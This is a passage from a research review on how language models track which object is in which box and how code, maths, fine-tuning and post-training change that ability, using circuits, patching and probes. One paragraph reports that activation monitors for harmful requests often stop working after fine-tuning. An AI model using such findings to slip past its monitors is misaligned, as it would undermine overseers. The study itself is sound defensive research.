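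DeepSeek-Math and Llemma were trained on code before mathematics, which makes their results even harder to interpret. If code and mathematics teach a model much the same thing, whichever comes second will seem to add little, so mathematics might have helped more if it had come first. A ceiling effect is not the explanation, because DeepSeek-Coder's 38% left plenty of room for improvement. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no model with continued pretraining on mathematics alone.

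### Later studies of mathematical training

Rho-Math-7B is Mistral 7B after continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, without a separate stage of training on code first. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Rho-Math-7B with Mistral 7B, and DeepSeek-Math with DeepSeek-Coder, on eight tests of general reasoning. They first fine-tuned all four models on the same general conversations, so that skill at following instructions would affect the results less.

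DeepSeek-Math beat DeepSeek-Coder on six of the eight tests, but Rho-Math beat Mistral on only four. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Mistral on conversations mixed with short mathematics solutions, one with solutions in words and the other with solutions that included code. Each version beat the model trained only on conversations in just two tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, Mistral scored 55.3, Rho-Math 57.0, and the two fine-tuned versions 53.8 and 54.1. These differences are small but consistent with the results on the boxes task, where continued pretraining on mathematical text helped a little and fine-tuning on solutions mostly didn't.

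By contrast, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on only 817 long solutions, in which the model checks and corrects its own work, improved its results by about 10% on a science test and 12% on a logic test, relative to its earlier scores. It also wrote longer answers on subjects other than mathematics. If the gains come from writing out more steps, Kim and colleagues' version of the boxes task would not show a similar gain, because its answer format leaves no room to work through the operations first.

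The training method can matter as much as the mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on one set of mathematics problems in different ways. Training it to imitate another model's long solutions improved its scores on several reasoning tests but lowered its average on four tests that require little reasoning from 45.7 to 21.1. On one of these four, a test of questions about a passage, its score fell from 10.0 to 1.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers to the same problems instead raised the average to 53.2 and the score on the passage questions to 28.2.

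FLoat-7B and OpenMathMistral may have lost accuracy on unaffected boxes for the same reason, since both learned by imitating worked answers. The losses would then be a side effect of narrow fine-tuning rather than of mathematics. This is a guess, because neither of these 2025 studies included the boxes task. Mistral 7B and Rho-Math-7B are both publicly available, so running them on the task would be an easy way to find out whether mathematical text helps a model that has had no separate code training.

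## Does fine-tuning build a new mechanism or strengthen the old one?

Arithmetic training raised Llama-7B's accuracy on the simplified boxes task from 66% to 82%. The training might have given the model a new mechanism for matching boxes with objects, or made its existing one more reliable. If fine-tuning only strengthened the existing mechanism, that mechanism must have formed in pretraining.

Prakash and colleagues identified the attention heads that Llama-7B relies on for entity tracking, then checked whether its fine-tuned versions Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B use the same heads. They conclude that fine-tuning enhances the old mechanism without fundamentally altering it. Their experiments show convincingly that the old mechanism survives fine-tuning, but less clearly that it accounts for the improvement in performance.

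### The circuit in Llama-7B

Suppose the description is "The coin is in Box F, the drum is in Box Q, the map is in Box X", and the model has to continue "Box Q contains the". (The real prompts have seven boxes.) The circuit that produces "drum" has four groups of heads, each working at one place in the text:

1. Five Structure Reader heads work at the "Q" in the description. They attend mainly to the words of their own clause, "the drum is in Box Q", and write what they gather into the vector at that "Q".
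2. Twenty Position Detector heads work at the "Q" in the question. They attend to the earlier "Q" and copy the position of the matching object, which here means roughly "second in the list".
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads work at the last word, "the". They attend to the "Q" in the question and copy the object's position from there.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads also work at the last word, mostly in later layers. They use the position to attend to "drum" in the description, copy it and raise its probability as the next word.

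The model carries a position through most of these steps and looks up the object only in the last one. To find where to attend, a head compares a query vector from the current place in the text with a key vector from each earlier place. It then copies value vectors from the places that match best. In steps 2 and 3, each group copies what the previous group wrote. In step 4, the position enters the Value Fetchers' queries and directs their attention to the drum.

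The total of 72 counts a head once for each group it belongs to, so head 23 of layer 11, which belongs to three groups, is counted three times. The published lists contain 67 different heads, out of 1,024 in the model.

The Structure Readers are the least understood. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what information these heads pass on, and named them after the words they attend to. Removing all five lowered the model's accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.58. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes them as gathering information about each box separately, which is plausible but goes beyond what the original experiments showed.

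### How the researchers found the heads

They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces the signal along one path between two components. The replacement comes from a noise run, in which the boxes, the objects and the question are random. The score for a path is

score = (*p*_patch − *p*_org) / *p*_org

where *p*_org is the probability of the right answer in the normal run and *p*_patch is its probability after the replacement. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The researchers first took the heads whose direct paths to the output had the most negative scores, which gave them the Value Fetchers. Then they searched for the heads that most affect the Value Fetchers, and so on backwards.

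The score ranks heads but provides no cutoff. Prakash and colleagues chose to keep 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72.

To check the result, they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average and left the MLPs alone. The circuit's accuracy on 500 questions was 0.66, the same as the full Llama-7B model's, so its faithfulness (its accuracy as a share of the full model's) was 1.00.

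### Position, label or object?

The Position Detectors might pass on the object itself ("drum"), the box label ("Q") or the object's position ("second"). In the example, all three lead to the same answer, so Prakash and colleagues designed pairs of prompts in which the three lead to different answers.

In one example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The researchers run the model on both and insert the outputs of some heads from the second run into the first. The second prompt's question depends on which kind of information they are testing for:

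| Information tested | Question in the second prompt | Answer to the original prompt if the heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What is in Box B? | cup |
| Box label | What is in Box Y? | pot |
| Position | What is in Box C? | cross |

The last row is the most informative. The computer is third in the second prompt, and the cross is third in the original. The cross is neither in the second prompt nor in the box that the original question asks about, so if the model answers "cross", the inserted outputs must have contained something like "third".

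Trying every combination of heads would take too long, so the researchers used desiderata-based component masking (DCM). It uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, to learn which heads to replace. DCM rewards a high score for the target answer and penalizes each replaced head, so it selects a small set of heads whose replacement raises that score.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried the position. The Structure Readers were not much involved in any of the three.

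In further tests, the model seemed to track position by counting box-object pairs rather than words, which fits the view of binding IDs as order markers. Inserting the Position Transmitters' outputs produced the predicted answer 35% of the time when the second prompt had extra text at the start, but only 25% when it had an extra box and object there. The meaning of the sentence also matters, since changing "is in" to "is not in" lowered the rate to 18%. The highest rate in these tests was only 38%, so the position in these few heads can't be all that determines the answer.

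### The old circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the Llama-7B circuit inside each fine-tuned model. They kept the same 72 heads, with the fine-tuned model's weights, and again replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages. The last two columns of the table show the accuracy of larger circuits that they later found separately in Goat and FLoat.

| Model | Whole model | Llama circuit | Faithfulness of Llama circuit | Goat circuit | FLoat circuit |
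|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The old circuit still works in all three models. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 or 0.01, but this is a weak control, because silencing more than 900 heads at random would ruin most models.

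The heads also carry the same kinds of information as before fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the prompt tests on the fine-tuned models, the Value Fetchers retrieved the object better than those in Llama-7B. The position heads performed about as well as Llama-7B's in Vicuna and Goat, and better in FLoat.

The original circuit's faithfulness of 0.89 mostly reflects what Llama-7B could already do, so it overstates how much of the fine-tuning gain the circuit explains. Goat's accuracy is 16 points higher than Llama-7B's, and the original circuit alone reproduces 7 of those points. In FLoat, it reproduces 6. More than half of the gain therefore depends on heads outside the circuit.

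### Moving outputs from one model to another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same question, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those from the same heads in Goat. If Llama does better with Goat's outputs, they contain something Llama's own outputs lack.

Llama reached Goat's full accuracy when given the outputs of Goat's Value Fetchers. The outputs of Goat's Position Transmitters also improved Llama substantially, but not to Goat's level. FLoat's outputs had similar effects. Fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama could not use their outputs, so these results are good evidence that the models still encode this information in the same way.

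Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from Goat into Llama is weaker evidence about where the gain comes from than copying the Position Transmitters' outputs. The Value Fetchers are the last step in the circuit, so their outputs already contain Goat's answer, and Llama would probably give that answer wherever in Goat the improvement had taken place. The Position Transmitters' outputs don't contain the object, so Llama's own Value Fetchers still had to find it, and they found it more often with Goat's position information. Better position information therefore explains part of the gain.

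The experiment also mixes old heads with new ones, because the patched heads come from Goat's circuit. Of the 56 patched Value Fetchers, at most 27 are also Value Fetchers in Llama's circuit. Full recovery could mean that the old heads improved, that new heads joined them, or both. Patching only the shared heads would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### What fine-tuning added

Prakash and colleagues separately found circuits of 175 heads each in Goat and FLoat, compared with 72 in Llama. They describe the larger circuits as roughly supersets of Llama's, though each contains only three quarters of Llama's heads (54 of 72). This is still far more overlap than chance would produce. Goat's 68 Value Fetchers include 27 of Llama's 40, whereas a random selection of 68 heads would include about 3.

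The difference in circuit size is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how many heads the researchers started with. They began with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the other two models, then dropped the unimportant ones. For the Structure Readers, they started with 5 heads in Llama and 40 in Goat. If they had started with 200 heads in Llama, they might have found a larger circuit there too.

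Llama-7B provides some evidence that many of the "added" heads in Goat's circuit could already help with the task before the arithmetic training. When the researchers silenced every head in Llama outside Goat's circuit, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. This is 11 of the 16 points that Goat gained, with no change to Llama's weights. Other heads in Llama were apparently interfering. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some heads work against the right answer, as others have found in GPT-2. Training may have helped partly by reducing this interference. However, FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy only to 0.69, so the effect depends heavily on which heads remain.

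Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tracked a similar process over longer training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model, on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right continuation is "Rebecca". The model scored the right name higher than the repeated one by about 3.5 before fine-tuning and by 26.8 after 100 passes through the data.

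Three changes contributed to the improvement. Heads that already copied the right name did so more strongly, new heads took on the same roles, and some backup heads, which normally act only when the main ones fail, became regular copying heads. After three passes, the new circuit scored 11.5, and the original circuit, run in the same fine-tuned model, differed by 2.2. After 100 passes, the new circuit scored 26.7 and the difference was only 0.4. The new heads therefore mattered most early on, and the old heads eventually accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

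Chhabra and colleagues also replaced only the original model's attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each word) with those from the fine-tuned model. This improved the original heads' performance too. This test is more specific than replacing a head's whole output, because the original model still has to do the copying.

### Models with known abilities

Nobody knows exactly what a model like Llama-7B could do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, software that turns a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

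In the main experiment, a model that could count the letter *a* in a string learned to count the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by still counting *a*s and adding one.

Models that rarely had to count *b*s in pretraining did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. When the learning rate (the size of each training update) was small, removing just 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its ability to count *a*s and damaged its ability to count *b*s. A probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal vectors. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small change like this that leaves the underlying ability intact.

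Models trained on simple stories showed a similar pattern. One model fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists put them in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A model whose pretraining data had no twists also began at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of its ability to write twists.

But fine-tuning could change the computation itself. In a Tracr model, attention moved away from the *a*s when the learning rate was larger and the shortcut was absent. Models with little earlier practice at counting *b*s also learned to count them properly if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. So a model being fine-tuned tends to reuse whatever already works for the new data, and learns something else when reuse isn't enough. Llama-7B could already match boxes with objects two times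 in three, so these experiments would lead us to expect reuse.

### Is the dispute partly about words?

Researchers have summarized these results in opposite ways. Jain and colleagues cite the entity-tracking study as further support for the view that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's abilities. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's individual responses, cites both studies as evidence that fine-tuning adds circuits.

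Some of this disagreement comes from how the change is described. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so if fine-tuning makes a head's output 50% larger, the effect is the same as keeping the old head and adding a new one that supplies the extra half. *TuCo* uses the second kind of description. It compares the output of each fine-tuned layer with what the pretrained layer would produce from the same input, and attributes the whole difference to fine-tuning. Under this description, any improvement can count as a new circuit, even if every head still does the same job.

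Experiments can settle narrower questions, such as whether the heads carry the same kind of information and whether restoring their old weights removes the gain. On the first question, the evidence for the arithmetic models favours enhancement of the old mechanism. Prakash and colleagues ran their prompt tests on the full Goat and FLoat circuits, and each group of heads, including the heads that Llama's circuit lacks, carried the same kind of information as in Llama.

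### Tasks that the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the model was already good at. GPT-2 picks the right name about 98% of the time before any fine-tuning, so it hardly needs a new mechanism. They instead fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematical problem, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. Training all the weights raised accuracy from 16–40% to 79–100%.

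Wang and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of nodes (attention heads and MLPs) and edges (connections through which one node affects a later one), and keep the most important 5% of the edges. Across saved stages of fine-tuning, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, relative to their original number. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing the connections between existing components.

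If that is right, comparing lists of heads could miss a lot, since the same heads could be connected in a new way. But the factor of two to three is weaker evidence than it seems. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges remains in the top 5%, so edges will usually change more than nodes even when the circuit has changed little.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence by using the edge changes to improve training. They gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with choosing five layers at random. Accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with random ones. On sequences it was 92.2% and 81.7%. So the edge changes identify layers that matter for learning the task, but this result doesn't show that the layers compute the answer in a new way.

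The objection only partly applies to Llama-7B, whose accuracy on the simplified boxes task is well above chance but far from perfect. The model already had a working mechanism that fine-tuning could strengthen, but fine-tuning could also have built a new one.

### Could these methods have found a new mechanism?

The old circuit still worked inside Goat, its heads carried the same kind of information, and Goat's outputs were useful to Llama. The opposite result on any of these would have counted against enhancement. Arithmetic training therefore did not replace the old mechanism, but it is harder to rule out a second mechanism working alongside it.

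One experiment leaves open the possibility that fine-tuning built a new mechanism. When Prakash and colleagues removed all 40 Value Fetchers from Llama, its accuracy fell to 0.19, but when they removed all 68 from FLoat, it still scored 0.51. FLoat can therefore get much of its accuracy from other heads, outside the circuit that is supposed to explain its performance. The researchers suggest that these may be backup heads that also existed in Llama, but nobody seems to have traced what they do. The prompt tests would not reveal a new mechanism in these heads, because they covered only heads inside the circuits and only three kinds of information.

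Two circuits can both be highly faithful and still contain different heads. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, searched for circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning it on science questions. Both circuits had a faithfulness slightly above 1, yet the second contained only about 52% of the heads in the first. This overlap was barely above chance, because each circuit held roughly half of the model's heads, and a random selection as large as the second would have contained 46% of the first circuit's heads on average. But the result comes from a single model, and without repeated searches in the unchanged model, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the search. Prakash and colleagues ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, which is a harder test than finding a faithful circuit in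 each.

Circuit comparisons can also detect large changes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models trained first to write from left to right and then to fill in hidden words in any order. It compares the 1,000 most important connections before and after the further training, so a difference in circuit size can't distort the result. The models reused more of their old connections when completing a sentence with the right name. On other tasks, they reorganized their connections, and the overlap in one comparison was only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

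Late pretraining can also change how much a model relies on a circuit. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuit for the same name task in OLMo-2-1B had a necessity score of 50–70% for most of pretraining, but only 9–13% after the final stage. For a different task, removing randomly chosen components did as much damage as removing a circuit of the same size, so tests that remove a circuit need a random control.

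A fairer test of enhancement would change the weights of particular heads and set the criteria for success in advance. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this for a different behaviour, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. They copied some of the base model's weights for the responsible heads into an assistant model, and its behaviour barely changed, so the difference between the two models does not lie in those weights. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model did change its behaviour, which shows that the method can detect a difference where there is one.

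Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention patterns between two stages of training. They decided beforehand that swapping their chosen layers must have more than twice the effect of swapping any random set. One of the two model families failed this test at first because some of the random sets included another important layer. New random sets without that layer had little effect.

A similar experiment should be possible with Goat, because LoRA stores the trained changes separately from the original weights. Applying only the changes to the 67 heads in Llama's circuit would show how much of the 16-point gain comes from changes to those heads. Cross-model patching can't show this, because a head's output also depends on everything the model computed before it.

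Such a test would still cover only one model and one set of arithmetic data. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single task and three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, and that more tasks and models are needed to show whether the finding is typical. None of the three was trained specifically on code, which produced the largest gains on the original boxes task.

Their prompts also contained no state-changing operations. Llama-7B almost never answers correctly after a single operation, so further training had no reliable updating mechanism to strengthen. Models such as Code Llama 13B update state better, which could be due to stronger heads, new connections or new heads. Tang and colleagues traced a circuit in Code Llama 13B that handles objects put into a box and has the same four groups, but they did not look for it in the base model, Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 13B answers about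 a quarter of single-operation questions correctly, which may be enough to search for an early version of that circuit.

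## What do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change?

Post-training helped Llama 2 7B track boxes affected by a single operation more than further training on code did, although developers don't design post-training to improve entity tracking. It may have taught the model to track the boxes, or it may only have helped the model use an ability it had gained in pretraining.

### The boxes task before and after post-training

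Kim and colleagues compared five general base models and six code models with the assistant versions developers had made from them. The table shows accuracy before and after post-training, and its last column is again a weighted average of the published scores.

| Starting model | Box unaffected (%) | One or more operations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 → 88.0 | 5.8 → 24.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.1 → 77.5 | 17.9 → 24.2 |
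| Llama 2 70B | 99.0 → 93.2 | 49.2 → 53.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71.8 → 70.3 | 6.5 → 18.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.8 → 93.2 | 24.0 → 31.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 90.9 → 96.2 | 11.2 → 22.1 |
| Code Llama 13B | 95.7 → 97.8 | 40.4 → 44.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | 94.7 → 95.1 | 45.5 → 49.7 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99.4 → 98.7 | 59.4 → 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97.2 → 91.7 | 38.4 → 33.7 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91.3 → 93.5 | 30.2 → 39.4 |

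All five general models improved on affected boxes. In the Llama 2 family, the gain shrank with size, from 19 points at 7B to 6 at 13B and 4 at 70B. Kim and colleagues conclude that smaller base models benefit more. The starting score may matter as much as size. DeepSeek and Gemma are close in size to the smallest Llama, but DeepSeek gained 12 points from a starting score of 6.5%, while Gemma gained 8 from 24.0%.

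Better lookup doesn't explain these gains, except perhaps in Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 70B became more accurate on affected boxes but less accurate on unaffected ones, so post-training can improve updating while making lookup worse.

Despite improving, the smallest model, Llama 2 7B's chat version, did only slightly better than the random baseline when a box had three or more operations. It answered 158 of 1,216 of these questions correctly, or 13%, while the baseline would get about 11%.

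The results were less even among the code models. DeepSeek-Coder got worse at every number of operations except six. Code Llama 13B improved on average, but only because it did better at one and two operations. With three or more, its correct answers fell from 286 to 249. Code Llama 70B Instruct was the best model in the study, with 64.9% on affected boxes, and it improved on its starting model at almost every number of operations.

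Kim and colleagues report "no consistent benefit" of alignment tuning in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that base models consistently benefit from it. Both statements are defensible because the abstract covers all the model families together, including DeepSeek-Coder, which did worse after tuning, while the conclusion separates the general models, which all improved, from the code models, which did not all improve. The conclusion is more informative, since the abstract alone does not suggest that ten of the 11 models did better on affected boxes.

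Each pair compares a model before any post-training with the same model after all of it. The developers also used different methods and data, which Kim and colleagues suggest may explain some of the differences. So these results can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Did the models learn to track or to answer?

Before post-training, Llama 2 13B scored three times as high as Llama 2 7B on affected boxes. Afterwards they scored about the same, at 24.2% and 24.9%. This suggests that the 7B model already had some ability that the plain prompt didn't elicit. If post-training had built the ability from nothing, the larger model should have learned at least as much as the smaller one.

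The prompts also gave the assistant versions an advantage. Kim and colleagues tried each of them with the plain prompt and with a chat format, which presents the worked examples as earlier exchanges with a user, and kept whichever did better on separate questions. They tested the starting models only with the plain prompt. The chat format worked better for the Llama 2 and DeepSeek chat models, the two that gained most, so these differed from their starting models in both prompt and weights. Gemma used the plain prompt in both versions and still gained eight points, so the prompt can't explain all of the gains.

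Training on conversations made almost no difference when the answer format was very simple. When Prakash and colleagues tested binding without operations, Vicuna-7B scored 0.67 and its base model 0.66, a difference of about five answers out of 500 that could easily be due to chance. The model only has to continue a sentence with one word, so skill at following instructions can't help much.

Drożdż and Heilbron separated tracking from answering more directly by testing OLMo 2 models with two answer formats, before and after post-training. When a model had to follow three numbered instructions and name the object's location in a single word, post-training raised accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points, and larger models gained more. When the test instead compared two continuations, post-training didn't help, and the 1B model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. They conclude that instruction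 tuning helps a model express what it tracks without improving the tracking.

The 1B model may also have done worse because of the format, since assistants are trained to reply to users and a story without a question is less familiar to them. The 32B model is harder to explain with Drożdż and Heilbron's account. Its base version did worse than the 13B base model on the continuations, but after post-training it scored 93.5% at stating locations, compared with 65.6% for the 13B model. If post-training only revealed the ability that the continuations measure, the 13B model should have stayed ahead. They treat the 32B model as an outlier and point to changes in how its developers trained it.

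### OLMo 2 7B, stage by stage

The developers of OLMo 2 7B released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave all of them the same binding test. (The other half of their preprint follows models through pretraining.)

Each trial lists several pairs of words, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by a block of irrelevant tokens and an unfinished sentence, "The task for lock is:". The pairs are random, so general knowledge doesn't help. Nothing changes after the list, so the test measures binding but not updating. The model's answer is the word it scores highest out of 25 possible words.

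| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 194 | 51.5 |
| After instruction tuning | 58 | 85.5 |
| After preference tuning | 49 | 87.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 | 88.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with instruction tuning. The later differences, of nine failures and one, are small enough to be chance.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe to read the right word from the model's vector at the end of the question. Its accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at instruction tuning and then levelled off. The correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible answers and the model's own ranking also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667.

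In *Legible Failures*, an earlier preprint from the same small company, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) found a similar gain. In a test with eight pairs, accuracy averaged 0.687 for the base model and 0.943 for the final assistant over three runs. They also kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each entity in turn, to check that the probe wasn't just detecting which words were in the prompt. The probe gave the word paired with the entity in the question 74.6% of the time in the base model and 93.5% in the assistant. A probe that ignored the question would have scored 12.5%.

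This result may not generalize to other models, because the stage comparison covers only one model from one family. The comparison also has no control, such as the same base model after an equal amount of further pretraining. Instruction tuning may have helped through the content of its examples rather than their question-and-answer form. Ravulapalli and Chadha call the comparison observational. They have not released the raw results or the script behind these counts, and they copied their original summary from a measurement log. Anyone can rerun the test on the public checkpoints, but no independent group appears to have published such a run.

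### Better answers without a new representation

A model can improve its answers without forming new links between entities and attributes. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe found the right word 78.7% of the time, while the model answered correctly 51.5% of the time. In the eight-pair test, the probe was right on 51.9% of the trials that the base model got wrong, so the vector often contained the right answer even when the model gave a different one.

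Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show that a model can answer wrongly even when its scores identify the right answer. The model chooses between two answers, A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It therefore always chooses A, although B's score is enough to tell which answer is right. Adding 1.5 to B's score would make the model right every time without changing what it computes about the text. So a probe that beats the model's answers doesn't show that information was lost inside the model. Accuracy can also jump without the model acquiring any new information.

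Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this idea in OLMo 2 7B by intervening in the base model. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the model's vector towards the probe's answer and let the remaining layers run. In a test with six pairs and a longer distracting passage, this raised accuracy from 0.487 to 0.760. The final assistant scored 0.887 on the same test without the shift, so the intervention closed about two-thirds of the gap without changing the weights. It corrected 63% of the base model's errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction corrected 3%. But they had trained the probe on hundreds of trials with known answers, which the model normally doesn't have. The experiment shows that the base model's vectors often contain enough information for a correct answer, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning works by a similar shift.

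Instruction tuning may have changed the representation, since the probe's accuracy rose by 17 points at that stage. The right word became easier to read from the vectors, perhaps because the binding became more reliable, or perhaps because the base model already stored it in a form that a simple classifier often misses.

This evidence also applies only to facts that stay the same. Ravulapalli and colleagues give results for pairs overwritten by a later instruction in only one model, Pythia-1.4B, and there the probe did little better than chance on the examples the model got wrong. The improvements on affected boxes after post-training may therefore need a different explanation.

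### Reinforcement learning on code

In OLMo 2, reinforcement learning came last, when few failures were left to remove. Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, from the same developers' next generation of models, is a better test of what reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without instruction or preference tuning first. They rewarded the model for solving coding problems.

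Ravulapalli and Chadha found that binding accuracy with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. With 300 trials, that is 24 fewer correct answers, a difference that would be only just significant if the trials were independent. Continued pretraining on code did help most models on the boxes task, but there a model learns to predict an enormous amount of code that people have written, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

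Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two kinds of probe to find out whether the model had lost the information or only used it less well. They trained a frozen probe once, on the base model, and applied it to later checkpoints, while they trained a new refitted probe at each checkpoint. If training moves the information to a different direction in the vector, the frozen probe will fail, but a refitted probe can still find the information. If training destroys the information, both will fail.

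Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the frozen probe and to 0.792 with the refitted probe, so retraining the probe recovered about half of the loss. The other half could mean that the model had lost some information, or that it had stored the information in a way that is harder for a simple classifier to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison can't separate these causes.

Their preprint also reports inconsistent results for refitted probes. It gives a p-value of 0.012 for the refitted probe's decline, but elsewhere reports that a refitted probe shows no detected trend on the same branch. The two analyses may cover different checkpoints. The preprint describes five checkpoints for this run, but the frozen probe's p-value (0.0004) is what a steady decline over seven would give. Either way, failing to detect a trend in so few checkpoints is weak evidence that nothing changed.

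Frozen probes also fail after other kinds of training. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes that detect content such as harmful requests or personal information in two assistant models. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of the frozen probes scored at least 0.05 lower on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, only 2% did. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. None of these probes measured binding, but the result is a reason not to treat a frozen probe's failure as evidence that a model has lost the information.

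### Separating the stages

Studies of other abilities also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows an 8B Llama model through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the model was more likely to find a right answer within 16 attempts after reinforcement learning than before it, but less likely to find one within 256. Reinforcement learning had apparently made some right answers more common and others rarer. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models' internal features after different kinds of training and finds that reinforcement learning added few new ones to the base model.

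No published comparison properly isolates the effect of a single training stage on binding. A stage's effect depends on what came before it, so the tiny change that reinforcement learning made in OLMo 2 doesn't show what it would have done right after instruction tuning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by training the same models with five different sequences of stages. Some skip preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and two apply them in opposite orders. Adding a binding test and the boxes task to such an experiment would show what each stage contributes.

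The Olmo 3 models allow a test of whether code caused the fall in binding accuracy that takes less compute. The developers trained four versions from the same base model, with about 105,000 prompts each, using rewards for code, mathematics, following instructions, or a general mixture. If accuracy fell only in the code version, the coding problems would be the likely cause, while a similar fall in all four would suggest that reinforcement learning itself was responsible.

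## When does binding appear during pretraining, and how much does model size matter?

Llama-7B could match boxes with objects two-thirds of the time before any fine-tuning, so it must have learned to bind during pretraining. Researchers can find out when this happens by testing a model's checkpoints, but only two published studies, both from 2026, appear to have done this for binding. In both, a model that had read about 17 billion tokens did little better than chance. Neither study followed updating through pretraining.

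### What public checkpoints allow

The Pythia family is the best suited to this work. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. The first is the untrained model, the next ten cover steps 1 to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step is one update of the weights and uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run covers 300 billion. Models of every size use the same tokenizer and are trained on the same text in the same order. A difference between the 410M and 1B models therefore can't come from their data, but this also means that Pythia can't be used to study the effect of different data.

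OLMo 2 differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, training text and schedule. It can show whether a result holds in another model family, but an OLMo 2 model can't be treated as another size of Pythia.

Some model families' checkpoints also start too late to show early changes. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the earliest public checkpoint of the original OLMo 1B was saved after 2 billion tokens of training, and the earliest for OLMoE, a related model, was saved after 20 billion.

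### Reading the binding at each checkpoint

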